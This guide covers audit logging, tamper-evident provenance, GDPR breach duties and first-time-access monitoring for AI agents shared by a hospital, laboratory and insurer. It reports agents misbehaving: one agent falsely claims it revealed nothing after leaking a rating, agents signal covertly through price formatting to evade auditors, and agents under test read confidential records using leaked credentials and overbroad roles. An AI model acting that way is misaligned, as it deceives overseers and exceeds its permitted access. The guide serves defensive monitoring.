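The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security logs. It has fields that record who acted and whether a control allowed or blocked the action. Query's *Data Classification*, a vendor's guide to part of the format, shows a confidentiality level and a reference to the policy behind it. The levels include Confidential, Secret and Restricted, so the format can carry a ranked label, but it would need an extra field for a set of permitted readers.

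Version 1.8.0 of OCSF, from March 2026, added a profile for AI. lmodel's *Class*, a third-party rendering of the next version, shows only two entries in that profile: a description of the model, and a message context covering protocols, roles and sessions. *AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, extends the format to agents' tool use and supports two common agent protocols.

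In *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, AWS expected the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN body for communications technology, to ratify OCSF by June 2026, but the text was still a draft in late August. ITU's *X.icd-schemas* (2026) proposes a tenth revision of the draft to repair its catalogue of events, and a Russian submission listed by the ITU (2026) raises "critical issues" with the draft. Companies can use the format without waiting for ratification.

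W3C PROV is a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where things come from. It can record that a summary derives from a test report, that a particular program produced it, and that the program acted on behalf of the hospital. This makes it well suited for the links between events and for the principal field. PROV has no standard term for a consent check or a refusal, and according to Wang and colleagues, it doesn't fully capture objects such as saved memories and messages between agents.

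Agent protocols create identifiers that are useful for tracing events. The Model Context Protocol gives each request an identifier so that software can match it to the reply. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, gives each task an identifier that both agents can log. Neither identifier shows why an agent was allowed to have the data. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) finds that delegation through A2A can cross organisational boundaries and carry real access rights, but has no accountability that a third party can verify cryptographically.

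| Standard | Supplies | Lacks | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Agent, version, conversation, data source, linked steps | Label, purpose, permission | In development, with no official release by 21 August |
| OCSF | Actor, decision, confidentiality level, policy | Reader set, consent | In use; ITU text still a draft in late August |
| W3C PROV | Derivation, responsibility, acting on behalf of others | Consent check, refusal | Finished in 2013 |
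| MCP and A2A messages | Request and task numbers | Label, purpose, verifiable delegation | In use |

For the claim dispute, the three partners could reasonably use OpenTelemetry to record the linked steps, add the missing fields under names they all agree on, and copy blocked actions and breaches into OCSF for the security teams.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own log

An agent in the joint Singapore and Korea tests sent a customer a confidential risk rating and then reported that it had revealed nothing, so a log based on the agent's account would not have recorded the leak.

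Wang and colleagues sort provenance records by whether they come from the software that runs the agent, a person or model judging the run afterwards, or the agent's own statements. They rank the agent's own statements as the weakest kind of record. These include a model's written reasoning, which is also text the model produced and may not reflect what shaped the output.

One event record can contain both reliable and unreliable entries. The message system can record when a message left and where it went, but not why it was sent. If the agent fills in the purpose field, it can write "claim C-4471" on a request that has nothing to do with that claim. The case system should therefore supply the purpose when it opens the task, and the record should mark any entry that comes from the agent.

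The logging software also has to run where the data passes. A gateway that relays messages to the insurer can log those messages, but it can't log an agent opening a local file or calling a tool directly. The hospital therefore needs one logging point at the message system and another in the software that runs the agent. The agent should not have permission to change or delete either log.

Partners also have to decide what happens when the log is down. The safest order is to write a log record, send the message, and then record that it was sent. If the first step fails, the system holds the message. This prevents unrecorded transfers, but a logging fault would halt every open claim, so an urgent clinical message needs a separate route with a person in charge of it.

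### Joining logs without sharing their contents

Ko and colleagues point out that legal or privacy rules can forbid organisations from putting all their logs in one place, which would be the simplest way to reconstruct a leak. They also give an example of what an attacker can do when nobody has the combined view. A purchasing agent at one company signals to a stock-control agent at another by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45. The second agent then overstates how much stock it needs, which benefits an outside supplier. Each message passes its format check, and neither company's auditor can connect the prices with the stock levels.

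Reid and colleagues propose that each organisation keep and sign its own part of the log, with a shared identity system linking the parts. For the claim dispute, this could work in four steps.

First, the partners give the dispute a random workflow number, and every handoff carries that number and the number of the preceding event. The agents also need shared identities, each tied to an organisation that the others can verify. Otherwise, as Reid and colleagues warn, a trace may lead to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. Identity systems from different vendors don't always work together, and no institution is clearly responsible for connecting them.

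Second, each organisation signs its records. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

Third, each organisation links its records in a hash chain. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint, like the one that shows whether a returned file has changed. If *rᵢ* is the record of event *i*, *nᵢ* is a random number and ‖ means "followed by", then

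*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *nᵢ* ‖ *rᵢ*)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so if the hospital later edits the third record, the third hash and all later hashes change. Without the random number, an outsider such as an insurer who knew the rest of a record could try both "allowed" and "blocked" and see which one gave the published hash.

Fourth, each organisation sends its new hashes to a common index, and every partner keeps a copy. Without this step, the hospital could edit a record and recompute everything after it. An index entry for a crossing holds the workflow number, the event number, the organisation, the number of the preceding event, the hash and the signature, but nothing about the patient's health.

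Suppose the patient complains that her insurer seems to know her test result. An investigator looks up W-58C1 in the index and finds the crossings between the three organisations. The investigator then asks the hospital for H-9154. The hospital hands over only that record and its random number, so the other records stay private. If the hash computed from them matches the one in the index, the hospital hasn't altered the record since it published the hash.

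Software can also use the index to flag some missing entries, because every crossing should have one from the sender and one from the recipient. It can't flag a transfer that neither side recorded, or one that an agent made through an unmonitored channel. The index also wouldn't reveal the signal hidden in the prices, because it doesn't include the prices. Auditors could only use it to identify which records to compare.

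### What a signature proves

A valid signature on H-9154 proves that someone with the hospital's key signed exactly this record. Reid and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove the action happened. It shows that the hospital vouched for the record's accuracy, which helps in a dispute because the hospital can't easily deny having made the statement.

A record can be false even if its signature is valid. If the hospital's website passes withdrawals to a clerk who enters them the next day, the consent system may show "active" for a patient who withdrew hours earlier, and the hospital would sign that entry in good faith. Someone who stole the signing key could also sign any entry they liked. A signature doesn't prove that the log is complete or that the recorded time is correct, although an index that timestamps each entry on arrival proves that the entry existed by that time.

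Wang and colleagues distinguish plain logs from tamper-evident ones, which reveal later changes, and from attested ones. Attestation usually means that secure hardware certifies the software that produced a record. They found no mention of signing, tamper evidence or attestation in the descriptions of tracing systems they reviewed. The survey is a curated selection, and a product may have features that its description leaves out, but a buyer shouldn't assume that an agent platform's log is protected against the company that holds it.

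### Leaks through the log itself

A detailed log can become the largest collection of restricted data in the workflow. OpenTelemetry warns that its fields for a model's input and output messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and it leaves them off by default. The hospital should keep them off when the workflow handles real patients' data. If it has to record some text to investigate a fault, it should give that text the same label as its source.

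The record of a blocked message can contain the rule that blocked it and references to the data, instead of the full text. Engineers are most tempted to save the full text of blocked messages, because they want to see why the policy engine stopped them. But the log would then contain the material that the engine kept from the insurer, often in a place that support staff can read.

Names and patterns also leak information. A file reference such as "psychiatric notes, second admission" discloses the admission, which is why the example uses D-7730. Someone who sees the same workflow number at the hospital, the insurer and a genetic counselling service may guess the test result without reading the messages. Only crossings between organisations need their own entries in the shared index. The hospital can publish one hash an hour to cover all its internal events.

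Many companies send their traces to an outside monitoring service. In the claim dispute, that service would be a fourth organisation. If the traces included any file from the dispute, sending them would break the contract, just as the laboratory's upload to the document-formatting company did.

Logs are often kept longer than the data they describe. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate its compliance, which is a reason to keep an event after deleting the file it refers to, but not indefinitely. Deleting a whole entry would break the hash chain, so the hospital can delete the record and its random number but keep the hash. The later links still work, and nobody can test guesses against the hash without the random number. The remaining entry may still count as personal data while another file connects W-58C1 to the patient, so the index needs an expiry date too.

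### Who must tell whom under the GDPR

The GDPR sets these duties when a personal data breach occurs:

| Who gives notice | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, such as the company that hosts an agent's model | The controller it works for | Without undue delay after becoming aware |
| Controller | Data protection authority | Where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
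| Controller | The people affected | Without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk |
| One separate controller | Another | No deadline in the GDPR, so the contract has to set one |

The notice to the authority describes the breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, the likely consequences and the response. A controller that doesn't have all of this within 72 hours can send it in stages. The controller must also document breaches it doesn't have to report, and can use a confirmed-breach event to start that documentation.

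The last row of the table matters most in a shared workflow. Suppose the insurer's staff find the heart panel result in a claim file at 09:00 on a Friday and tell the hospital at 09:00 on Monday. The hospital's 72 hours start on Monday, when it becomes aware, and end on Thursday. The hospital can therefore meet its deadline and still notify the authority six days after the insurer found the result. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a controller is considered aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, so a short investigation may add to the delay.

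The legal definition is also narrower than the partners might expect. It covers security failures that lead to the loss or alteration of data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. The psychiatric notes that reached a billing clerk would probably count, even though they never left the hospital. The raised premium might not, because the insurer was entitled to hold the test order, even though it misused it. The misuse could still be unlawful, but it might not trigger the 72-hour deadline.

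In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to authorities only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Partners should check which rule is in force when they write their agreement.

### The Medicare portal

A data holder can go months without learning of a breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

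The case did not involve a shared workflow, so it is not evidence of how partners in one behave. But it shows a weakness in rules that start a deadline when the data holder becomes aware of an incident. A 72-hour deadline of that kind does not start if nobody has told the holder. Asana, by comparison, wrote to its affected customers twelve days after it found the fault in its connector.

For the disputed claim, whichever organisation learns of a problem first should have to notify the others, even if its own data is safe and its own agent caused the problem. Contracts with the companies that supply the models and agents should include the same duty, since those companies may see signs of misbehaviour that the hospital can't. These duties don't help when nobody has noticed the breach, so the partners have to rely on their own monitoring to detect it.

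### What the recipient can still delete

Early notice gives the recipient more options. If the insurer is notified within minutes, while its agent is still on the task, its software can halt the agent, discard the context and keep the result out of memory. An hour later, there may be several copies of the data, but the insurer can still delete them if its event records link each one to the crossing that brought the data in.

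Backups usually take longer to clear. The insurer may have to wait for them to expire and meanwhile keep a list of items that nobody is allowed to restore. It can't make a claims handler forget what they have read. If someone traces a decision based on the result, such as a higher premium, to the leak, the insurer can reverse it, but otherwise it can't.

The insurer should delete the content but keep the event records, which are evidence of where the result went. It should then send the hospital a signed list of what it deleted. Like any other signed record, the list commits the insurer to a statement that the hospital can't check against the insurer's systems.

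### A joint incident plan

Reid and colleagues recommend that participants agree on a joint response plan before any incident, and that their agreement require them to report incidents to one another. A failure that spreads through several organisations may be visible in only one of them, and without these reports the others would have to discover it separately.

The plan should first define an incident more broadly than the GDPR does. For the claim dispute, the definition could cover any restricted data held by someone unauthorised, any use outside the agreed purpose and any crossing between organisations that has only one entry in the index. A suspected incident should be enough to trigger a first notice, and four hours is a reasonable limit for sending it. The notice needs only the workflow number, the event numbers and a contact.

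Each organisation should name someone who can answer at any hour and has the authority to halt its agents. The hospital can't switch off the insurer's agent, so the plan has to state when the insurer must do so at the hospital's request. Halting a few claims unnecessarily is better than letting an agent keep forwarding a test result while the organisations argue about the evidence.

The partners should also decide who notifies the authority and who speaks to the patient. Each controller keeps its own legal duties, but the patient shouldn't receive three contradictory letters. The hospital is the natural choice to speak to her here, since she knows it and it ordered the test.

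The plan should require every partner to suspend routine deletion of the relevant event records, and it should list which records each partner will disclose and to whom. If two signed records conflict, someone has to decide which one the partners will act on. The partners could name an outside examiner in advance and give the examiner permission in the contract to see both records. The plan should also set the conditions for reconnecting the agents, including new tests if anyone has changed a model, a tool or a rule.

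Before going live, the partners can rehearse all of this with an invented patient. One of them puts a test result in the wrong claim file without warning the others, and they measure how long it takes to find the crossing, halt the agents and locate every copy. If the people on call can't find H-9154 or don't know whom to phone at the insurer, the partners learn this before any real patient's data is involved.

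## Detecting first-time access to restricted data

Months after the disputed claim, the insurer's pricing agent found a note about the patient's test order and raised her premium. No pricing agent had used a test order before. Software that compared each access with past ones could have detected this first use before the premium changed, even though the label allowed the insurer to read the data.

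An access is first-time if there is no record of the same actor accessing the same kind of data before. It is a weak sign of trouble by itself, because agents often take on new work. The partners therefore need a precise definition of "first" and a way to filter out most of the harmless cases.

### What "first" refers to

Monitoring software turns each access into a *key*, usually a pair such as an agent's role and a dataset. It keeps a history of past accesses over a window of length *W*. An access *e* at time *t* is first-time if the history contains no access *e′*, at time *t′*, for which

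*key*(*e′*) = *key*(*e*) and *t* − *W* ≤ *t′* < *t*

The result depends on which pair the software counts:

| Pair counted | Example of a first-time access | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent role and dataset | A pricing agent reads test orders | A familiar role using familiar data for a new purpose |
| Organisation and dataset | An agent of the insurer reads the laboratory's sample log | Data moving between teams inside the insurer |
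| Principal and label | A billing clerk, through any agent, reads Sealed data | A different dataset with the same label |
| Purpose and data category | An agent uses genetic data to set a premium | A false or vague purpose |

Counting accesses by organisation and dataset would have missed the raised premium, because the insurer's claims agent already read test orders every day. Counting them by role and dataset would have caught it if the note in memory was still linked to the test order.

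The records agent reads psychiatric notes all the time, so counting by role and dataset would miss the billing clerk who obtained them through it. Counting by principal and label would raise an alert, because the clerk has never read Sealed data. The partners should run at least these two counts, and add purpose and data category if their case systems record purposes reliably.

Detecting first-time access requires deciding how much data makes up one dataset. If each patient's file is a separate dataset, every new claim produces a first-time access. If all the hospital's records are one dataset, an agent that has read a single test order can move on to psychiatric notes without an alert. It usually works best to treat each kind of record, such as test orders, as one dataset.

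### Why counting by instance fails

Many systems start a new instance of an agent for each task and shut it down afterwards. Suppose the insurer's claims agent handles 300 claims a day and reads four kinds of record for each. If the software tracks access separately for each instance, it reports 1,200 first-time accesses a day, all routine. An instance that misuses data looks no different, because no instance has an earlier history to compare against.

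Counting by login credential can fail in the same way. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend giving an agent access only when a task needs it and revoking it when the task ends. This is good security practice, but if each task gets a new credential, no credential will have accessed the data before. There are also many machine identities to count, since Kurtz and Krawiecka report that they outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1.

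The software should count first-time access by role and keep the agent's instance number for investigations. The system that starts the agent has to supply the role. Otherwise, an agent could call itself a claims agent and take on that role's access history.

### First access and first crossing

A first crossing occurs when data with a given label and owner first appears in the context of another organisation's agent. The key consists of the owner, the label and the receiving organisation.

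A first access to restricted data can happen without a first crossing between organisations, and vice versa. The hospital's billing agent may open psychiatric notes for the first time without any data leaving the hospital. An agent may also read heart panel results for years before it first includes one in a message to the insurer.

First crossings are easier to monitor because there are so few possible keys. The claim dispute has three owners, five labels and, for each owner, two other organisations that could receive the data:

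3 × 5 × 2 = 30

Only five of these keys appear on the partners' data-flow map, all with the label Claim. The partners can enter those five in the history before they start, so that software can flag any of the other 25 the first time it occurs. A fourth organisation always produces a new key, so the laboratory's upload of the timeline to the document-formatting company would raise an alert even though the timeline was labelled Open.

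The hospital can see what it sends, but only the insurer can see what enters its own agent's context. The hospital should therefore treat sending a message as the crossing, and the insurer should check again when the message arrives.

Summaries are harder to handle because they may have lost their labels. Wang and colleagues represent an agent's run as a graph that links tool results, saved memories and messages. Software could follow the links back from an outgoing message to a restricted record. Some links are only "candidates", meaning that content may have contributed to a later statement. A candidate link is enough to hold a message for review, but it doesn't prove that the message contains restricted data. No benchmark in Wang and colleagues' catalogue tests the complete chain of links, so there is little evidence of how reliable this tracing would be.

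### The algorithm step by step

For each access, the software does the following:

1. It builds the key from the event record.
2. It looks for the key in the history. If the key is there and hasn't expired, the software updates the date of last use and lets the access proceed.
3. If the key is missing and the data isn't restricted, it adds the key and lets the access proceed.
4. If the data is restricted, it looks for a valid permission covering this actor and purpose. If it finds one, it logs the access for later sampling and adds the key.
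5. If it finds none, it compares the access with what similar agents do, then either alerts a reviewer or holds the access for approval.
6. It adds the key from step 5 only after a reviewer has accepted the access.

Without step 6, the first attempt would add the key to the history, so the second attempt would proceed without an alert, even if a reviewer had refused the first.

A short history window produces false alarms for infrequent work. With a window of 90 days, a job that runs on 1 July and again on 1 October counts as first-time access on both dates, because the gap is 92 days. A long window can hide access that resumes long after it should have ended. A reasonable starting point is 180 days, with annual jobs entered by hand.

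A key should expire early if the reason for it ends, for example because a contract lapses or a team loses its right to the data. A new model, new instructions or a new tool also makes the history less relevant. Deleting the whole history after every update would trigger a large number of alerts, so the software could delete only the keys for restricted data.

*New agents.* Every access by a new role is first-time. Many products spend the first few weeks learning a baseline without raising alerts, but any leak during that period becomes part of the baseline. For a shared workflow, it is better to start with the keys that the data-flow map requires and check everything else from the first day. The partners can also hold a new role's unexpected accesses at first and switch to alerts later. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a similar idea in a February 2026 Cloud Security Alliance framework, in which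 agents earn more autonomy over four levels by proving trustworthy.

The software can assess an agent's first access by checking whether similar agents already read the same data. If nine of the insurer's ten claims roles read test orders, the tenth role's first access is probably routine. If none of its six pricing roles reads them, a pricing agent's first access deserves attention. However, agents built on the same model can share a fault. If an update makes all six pricing roles read test orders within an hour, the sixth to do so looks normal compared with the other five. The software should therefore ignore recent accesses by similar agents, perhaps those from the past week. It should use the comparison only to rank alerts, because a common practice can still be a violation.

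*Alerting or holding.* An alert lets work continue, but by the time a reviewer reads it, the data is in the agent's context. Holding the access prevents this but delays the task. The choice should depend on how easily the organisation can undo the access. An alert is often enough for an access inside the hospital, but the hospital should hold restricted data the first time it is about to cross to another organisation. Urgent clinical messages need a separate route, as they do when the log is down.

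When the pricing agent tries to open the test order, the software finds no earlier use by that role. The patient's consent covers only the claim, so there is no valid permission for pricing. None of the similar roles uses test orders either. The insurer should hold the request even though no data would leave the company, because the next step would be a decision that affects the patient.

Checks for first-time access supplement run-time blocking by label, which stops accesses that the labels forbid. The checks are most useful when a label is wrong or too broad, or doesn't cover the purpose of the access.

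### Existing tools and their error rates

Security teams already use *user and entity behaviour analytics*, software that learns what each account, device or program normally does and flags unusual activity. Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring service, can mark the first time a user accesses a resource. It also compares users with their peers, identified partly by shared group memberships. Some of its checks look back 180 days.

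Elastic Security, another monitoring product, has a "new terms" rule that resembles the algorithm above. An administrator chooses up to three fields and a history window, and the rule raises an alert when a new combination appears. The hospital could use agent role, dataset and label as the three fields. Amazon GuardDuty, which monitors cloud accounts, uses a more statistical method that models the usual requests to stored files and flags unusual ones, considering who made the request, where it came from and which storage area it reached.

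These tools work mainly with accounts, addresses and resources. They can't detect whether a patient consented unless the organisation adds that information to the logs. Some of the usual signs of a misused employee account, such as working at night or opening hundreds of files in a few minutes, may be normal for agents.

Published error rates for first-time alerts about agents are hard to find. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) gives figures for a broader category, AI-related alerts in companies' security operations centres. These alerts rose 685 per cent between February and June 2026; 94.1 per cent were noise and 5.8 per cent were genuine risks.

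These figures cover many kinds of alert, so they are only a rough guide to first-time access. They also don't include a miss rate, which matters because a tool that raised very few alerts could have a high share of genuine ones and still miss most violations.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose that the insurer's agents make 10,000 accesses a day. Fifty are first-time, and on average 0.09 of those are true violations, which is about one every 11 days or 33 a year. If the software sends every first-time access to a reviewer, the share of real alerts is

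0.09 / 50 = 0.18%

Two filters improve this. The first keeps only restricted data, which leaves two alerts a day:

0.09 / 2 = 4.5%

Of those two alerts, 1.91 are benign. The second filter drops the 80 per cent of benign alerts that have a valid permission on record:

1.91 × 0.2 + 0.09 ≈ 0.47

0.09 / 0.47 ≈ 19%

| Alerts sent to the reviewer | Alerts per day | Alerts per year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
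| All first-time accesses | 50 | 18,250 | 0.18% |
| Restricted data only | 2 | 730 | 4.5% |
| Restricted data without a valid permission | 0.47 | 172 | 19% |

With both filters, the reviewer handles about one alert every two days, and roughly one in five alerts is real. That is better than 5.8 per cent, but the inputs are invented, and an insurer would have to replace them with its own counts.

The calculation also assumes that every violation involves data the software recognises as restricted, that no violation has a permission on record that looks valid, and that the reviewer correctly identifies every real violation. Uploading the timeline would break the first assumption because the timeline was labelled Open.

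Suppose that the second assumption is wrong, and a third of violations appear to have permission, perhaps because an agent entered "claims handling" as the purpose of a pricing task. The filter then drops 0.03 violations a day and leaves 0.06:

0.06 / (0.382 + 0.06) ≈ 14%

The share of alerts that are real falls only from 19 to 14 per cent, so a manager who watched only that figure might not notice that the insurer now misses about 11 violations a year. Reviewing a random tenth of the dropped alerts would take about one extra check a week but would find only about one of those 11 violations a year. Recording the purpose outside the agent would help more.

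### What the signal misses

First-time checks have four main gaps, each of which needs another kind of check:

| Gap | Example | Other check |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of access already granted | A claims agent reads thousands of test orders it doesn't need | Volume limits, decoy records |
| Leak already present during the learning period | A connector exposes other customers' files from its first day | Comparing the history with the data-flow map |
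| Unlabelled data | An agent shares a screenshot of a patient's record | Content scans, decoy text |
| Combined answers | The insurer works out the heart panel result | Cumulative disclosure counts |

The second gap is serious for monitoring software that learns by itself. Asana's connector appears to have had its fault since its first release, so software that started learning that day could have treated the improper access as normal. Before relying on a learned history, the partners should review its keys for restricted data and remove any that the data-flow map doesn't explain.

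A *volume limit* caps how much a role can read in a given period. The limit should be based on how much the role's work requires. If an insurer's agent normally needs at most two test orders per claim and has 30 open claims, it should need no more than 60, so a request for a 61st would go to a reviewer. This catches bulk copying, but not an agent that misuses one record a day.

#### Decoy records

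A *decoy record* is an invented record that no legitimate task needs. For example, the hospital could create a fictitious patient with psychiatric notes and no claims. Any agent that opens the notes has gone outside its task, so the software can raise an alert without a history of the agent's earlier accesses, even if the agent's permissions allow this one.

Some legitimate programs will also open the notes, such as a backup program that copies every file or a search tool that may scan them all. The hospital should exempt these programs and raise an alert when the text enters an agent's context. It also has to keep the fictitious patient out of treatment lists, bills and medical statistics.

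Decoys can also help with unlabelled data. The hospital could put a distinctive phrase in an unlabelled document and search outgoing messages for it. If the insurer and the laboratory each receive a version with a different phrase, a copy found elsewhere shows whose version leaked. But an exact search would miss a paraphrase, and an agent that opens only the files named in its task will never open a decoy. The partners should know that decoys exist, but not where they are.

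Some defenders use decoys to disrupt attackers. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports on deceptive prompts that lure attacking agents into dead ends. In tests, these cut attack success by up to 91 per cent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. These figures don't show how often a decoy record would reveal a leak. Using such prompts in a shared workflow would also be risky, because a partner's legitimate agent might read them.

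#### Cumulative disclosure counts

Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. A *cumulative disclosure count* tracks what each recipient has learned about a person over time, from all sources. For a patient *p* and a recipient *r*, the software keeps a set *F*(*p*, *r*) of the kinds of fact that *r* has received. The partners also list the risky combinations. The software raises an alert when the set contains every item in a listed combination *C*:

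*C* ⊆ *F*(*p*, *r*)

In the claim dispute, one such combination is the list of tests billed and the rule on when doctors order a variant confirmation. The rule is general, so the software has to add it to the insurer's set for every patient. The software should run the check before sending an answer, while it can still withhold the second fact.

The partners can list only the combinations of facts they have thought of. Counting the facts each partner receives is simpler and catches some of the combinations they missed. Under the data-flow map, the insurer receives three facts from the hospital: the date of the quality check, its outcome and the reason for the repeat. The list of tests billed would be a fourth, so it would trigger a review even if nobody had foreseen what the insurer could infer from the combination.

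Neither the hospital nor the laboratory can keep the full count alone, because each sees only the questions it receives. The insurer has both answers, but it would be monitoring itself. The hospital and the laboratory could instead exchange short codes that identify the kinds of facts they have disclosed under each workflow number, without sharing the facts. The codes still reveal some information, so the contract has to permit the exchange, and the codes should expire when the claim closes.

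### The Indian organisations that noticed nothing

On 17 October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* reported that AI systems being tested had read confidential files at several Indian businesses without the businesses noticing. The article named no source, but other coverage can be traced to one.

A Reuters story from the previous day, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026), attributes the account to the 15 October statement by India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, that Bot Mutiny also covered. A PTI story, *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (The New Indian Express, 2026), identifies the original source as CERT-In's advisory CIAD-2026-0049, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors".

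The advisory describes two groups of incidents. In the first, agents under test gained access using credentials left in application files and public code repositories, as well as overly broad cloud roles. None of the affected organisations detected this access. In every case, the AI developer discovered it by reviewing its own agents' activity and reported it.

The second group consists of attacks by criminals using freely available AI tools, which CERT-In found through its own searches. Bot Mutiny credited those searches with helping to uncover the access by agents under test, but PTI treats the two discoveries separately. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, whereas Reuters and PTI say none of them detected the access. The difference may arise because Business Standard also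 counts the criminals' victims.

The first group contains only cases that developers disclosed, and an organisation that caught an agent early might not appear in it, so "none" is not a detection rate for rogue agents in general. The case is still strong evidence that agents can read restricted records without the owner noticing, since it involved more than one developer and more than one organisation.

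First-time checks would have caught some kinds of access more easily than others. If an agent used an overly broad cloud role that had never read the records before, an ordinary check for new pairs of role and dataset would have flagged it. If an agent used the credential of a program that read the same records every day, a check on account and dataset would have missed it, because that pair was not new. The organisation would have needed to check a different pair, such as the credential and the network address using it. The news reports don't give the number of incidents of each kind.

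In a blueprint dated 25 May 2026, CERT-In (2026) warned organisations against relying solely on periodic assessments and recommended continuous monitoring, strong identity controls and minimal permissions.

### Who sees the alert

In the Indian cases, the data owners didn't have the information that the developers had. The same was true for months in the Australian Medicare breach. Parnes (2026) makes a related complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that a playbook from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves victims exposed.

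A shared workflow can have this problem even when every partner is honest. When the insurer's pricing agent opens the test order, only the insurer's software can detect the access. The hospital supplied the data and knows the patient, but it receives no alert unless the contract requires one. The insurer's reviewer may think the access is acceptable because the pricing team asked for it.

Each alert about another organisation's data should therefore go to someone at the organisation whose agent accessed the data, who can halt the agent, and to someone at the organisation that owns the data, who can judge whether the owner intended the access. When the hospital forwards the laboratory's data to the insurer, the laboratory should receive the alert because it owns the data, even though it sent nothing to the insurer itself.

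If the software has held the access, the owner should decide whether to release it, because only the owner may allow new readers. The access should stay on hold if the owner doesn't reply. An automatic release after an hour would let data through whenever the owner was asleep.

Like a log entry, an alert can leak data, so it should contain only the event number, the agent's role, the label and the reason for the alert. The reviewer can look up other details if their permissions allow it.

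### Reviewer overload

One danger of multi-agent systems, according to Reid and colleagues, is that human oversight becomes saturated before people can intervene. This could happen at the insurer. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, 50 alerts a day take 500 minutes, but a seven-hour day has only 420. Eight alerts would be left unread each day, or 160 after 20 working days, not counting any that arrive at weekends.

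A reviewer who kept up would still see about 550 false alarms for each real violation. After hundreds of harmless alerts, many people would start approving them unread. With both filters, the reviewer would see about four false alarms for each real violation and spend less than five minutes a day on reviews, on average.

If the insurer's agent traffic grew almost eightfold, as AI-related alerts did in the first half of 2026, the unfiltered system would produce about 390 alerts a day and the filtered system fewer than four.

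An average alert rate doesn't show how many alerts arrive in the busiest hours. An update that changes how a claims role works could cause dozens of first-time accesses at once. The software should group alerts with the same key and cause so that a reviewer makes one decision per group. An attacker could also cause a burst deliberately to hide one important access. When the queue gets too long, the software should hold further first-time accesses to restricted data and leave lower-ranked alerts for later.

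CERT-In found that AI tools had shortened the criminals' attacks from days to a few hours, so an alert left until the next morning may be read too late. An insurer without reviewers at night should hold more accesses until morning, even though this will delay some claims.

A language model can group alerts and gather the relevant records, but it shouldn't close an alert about restricted data on its own, because it may make the same mistake as the agent it is checking. The partners can test the human reviewers by slipping invented violations into the queue. If reviewers approve several of these, the partners should first reduce the number of alerts, since telling tired reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help.
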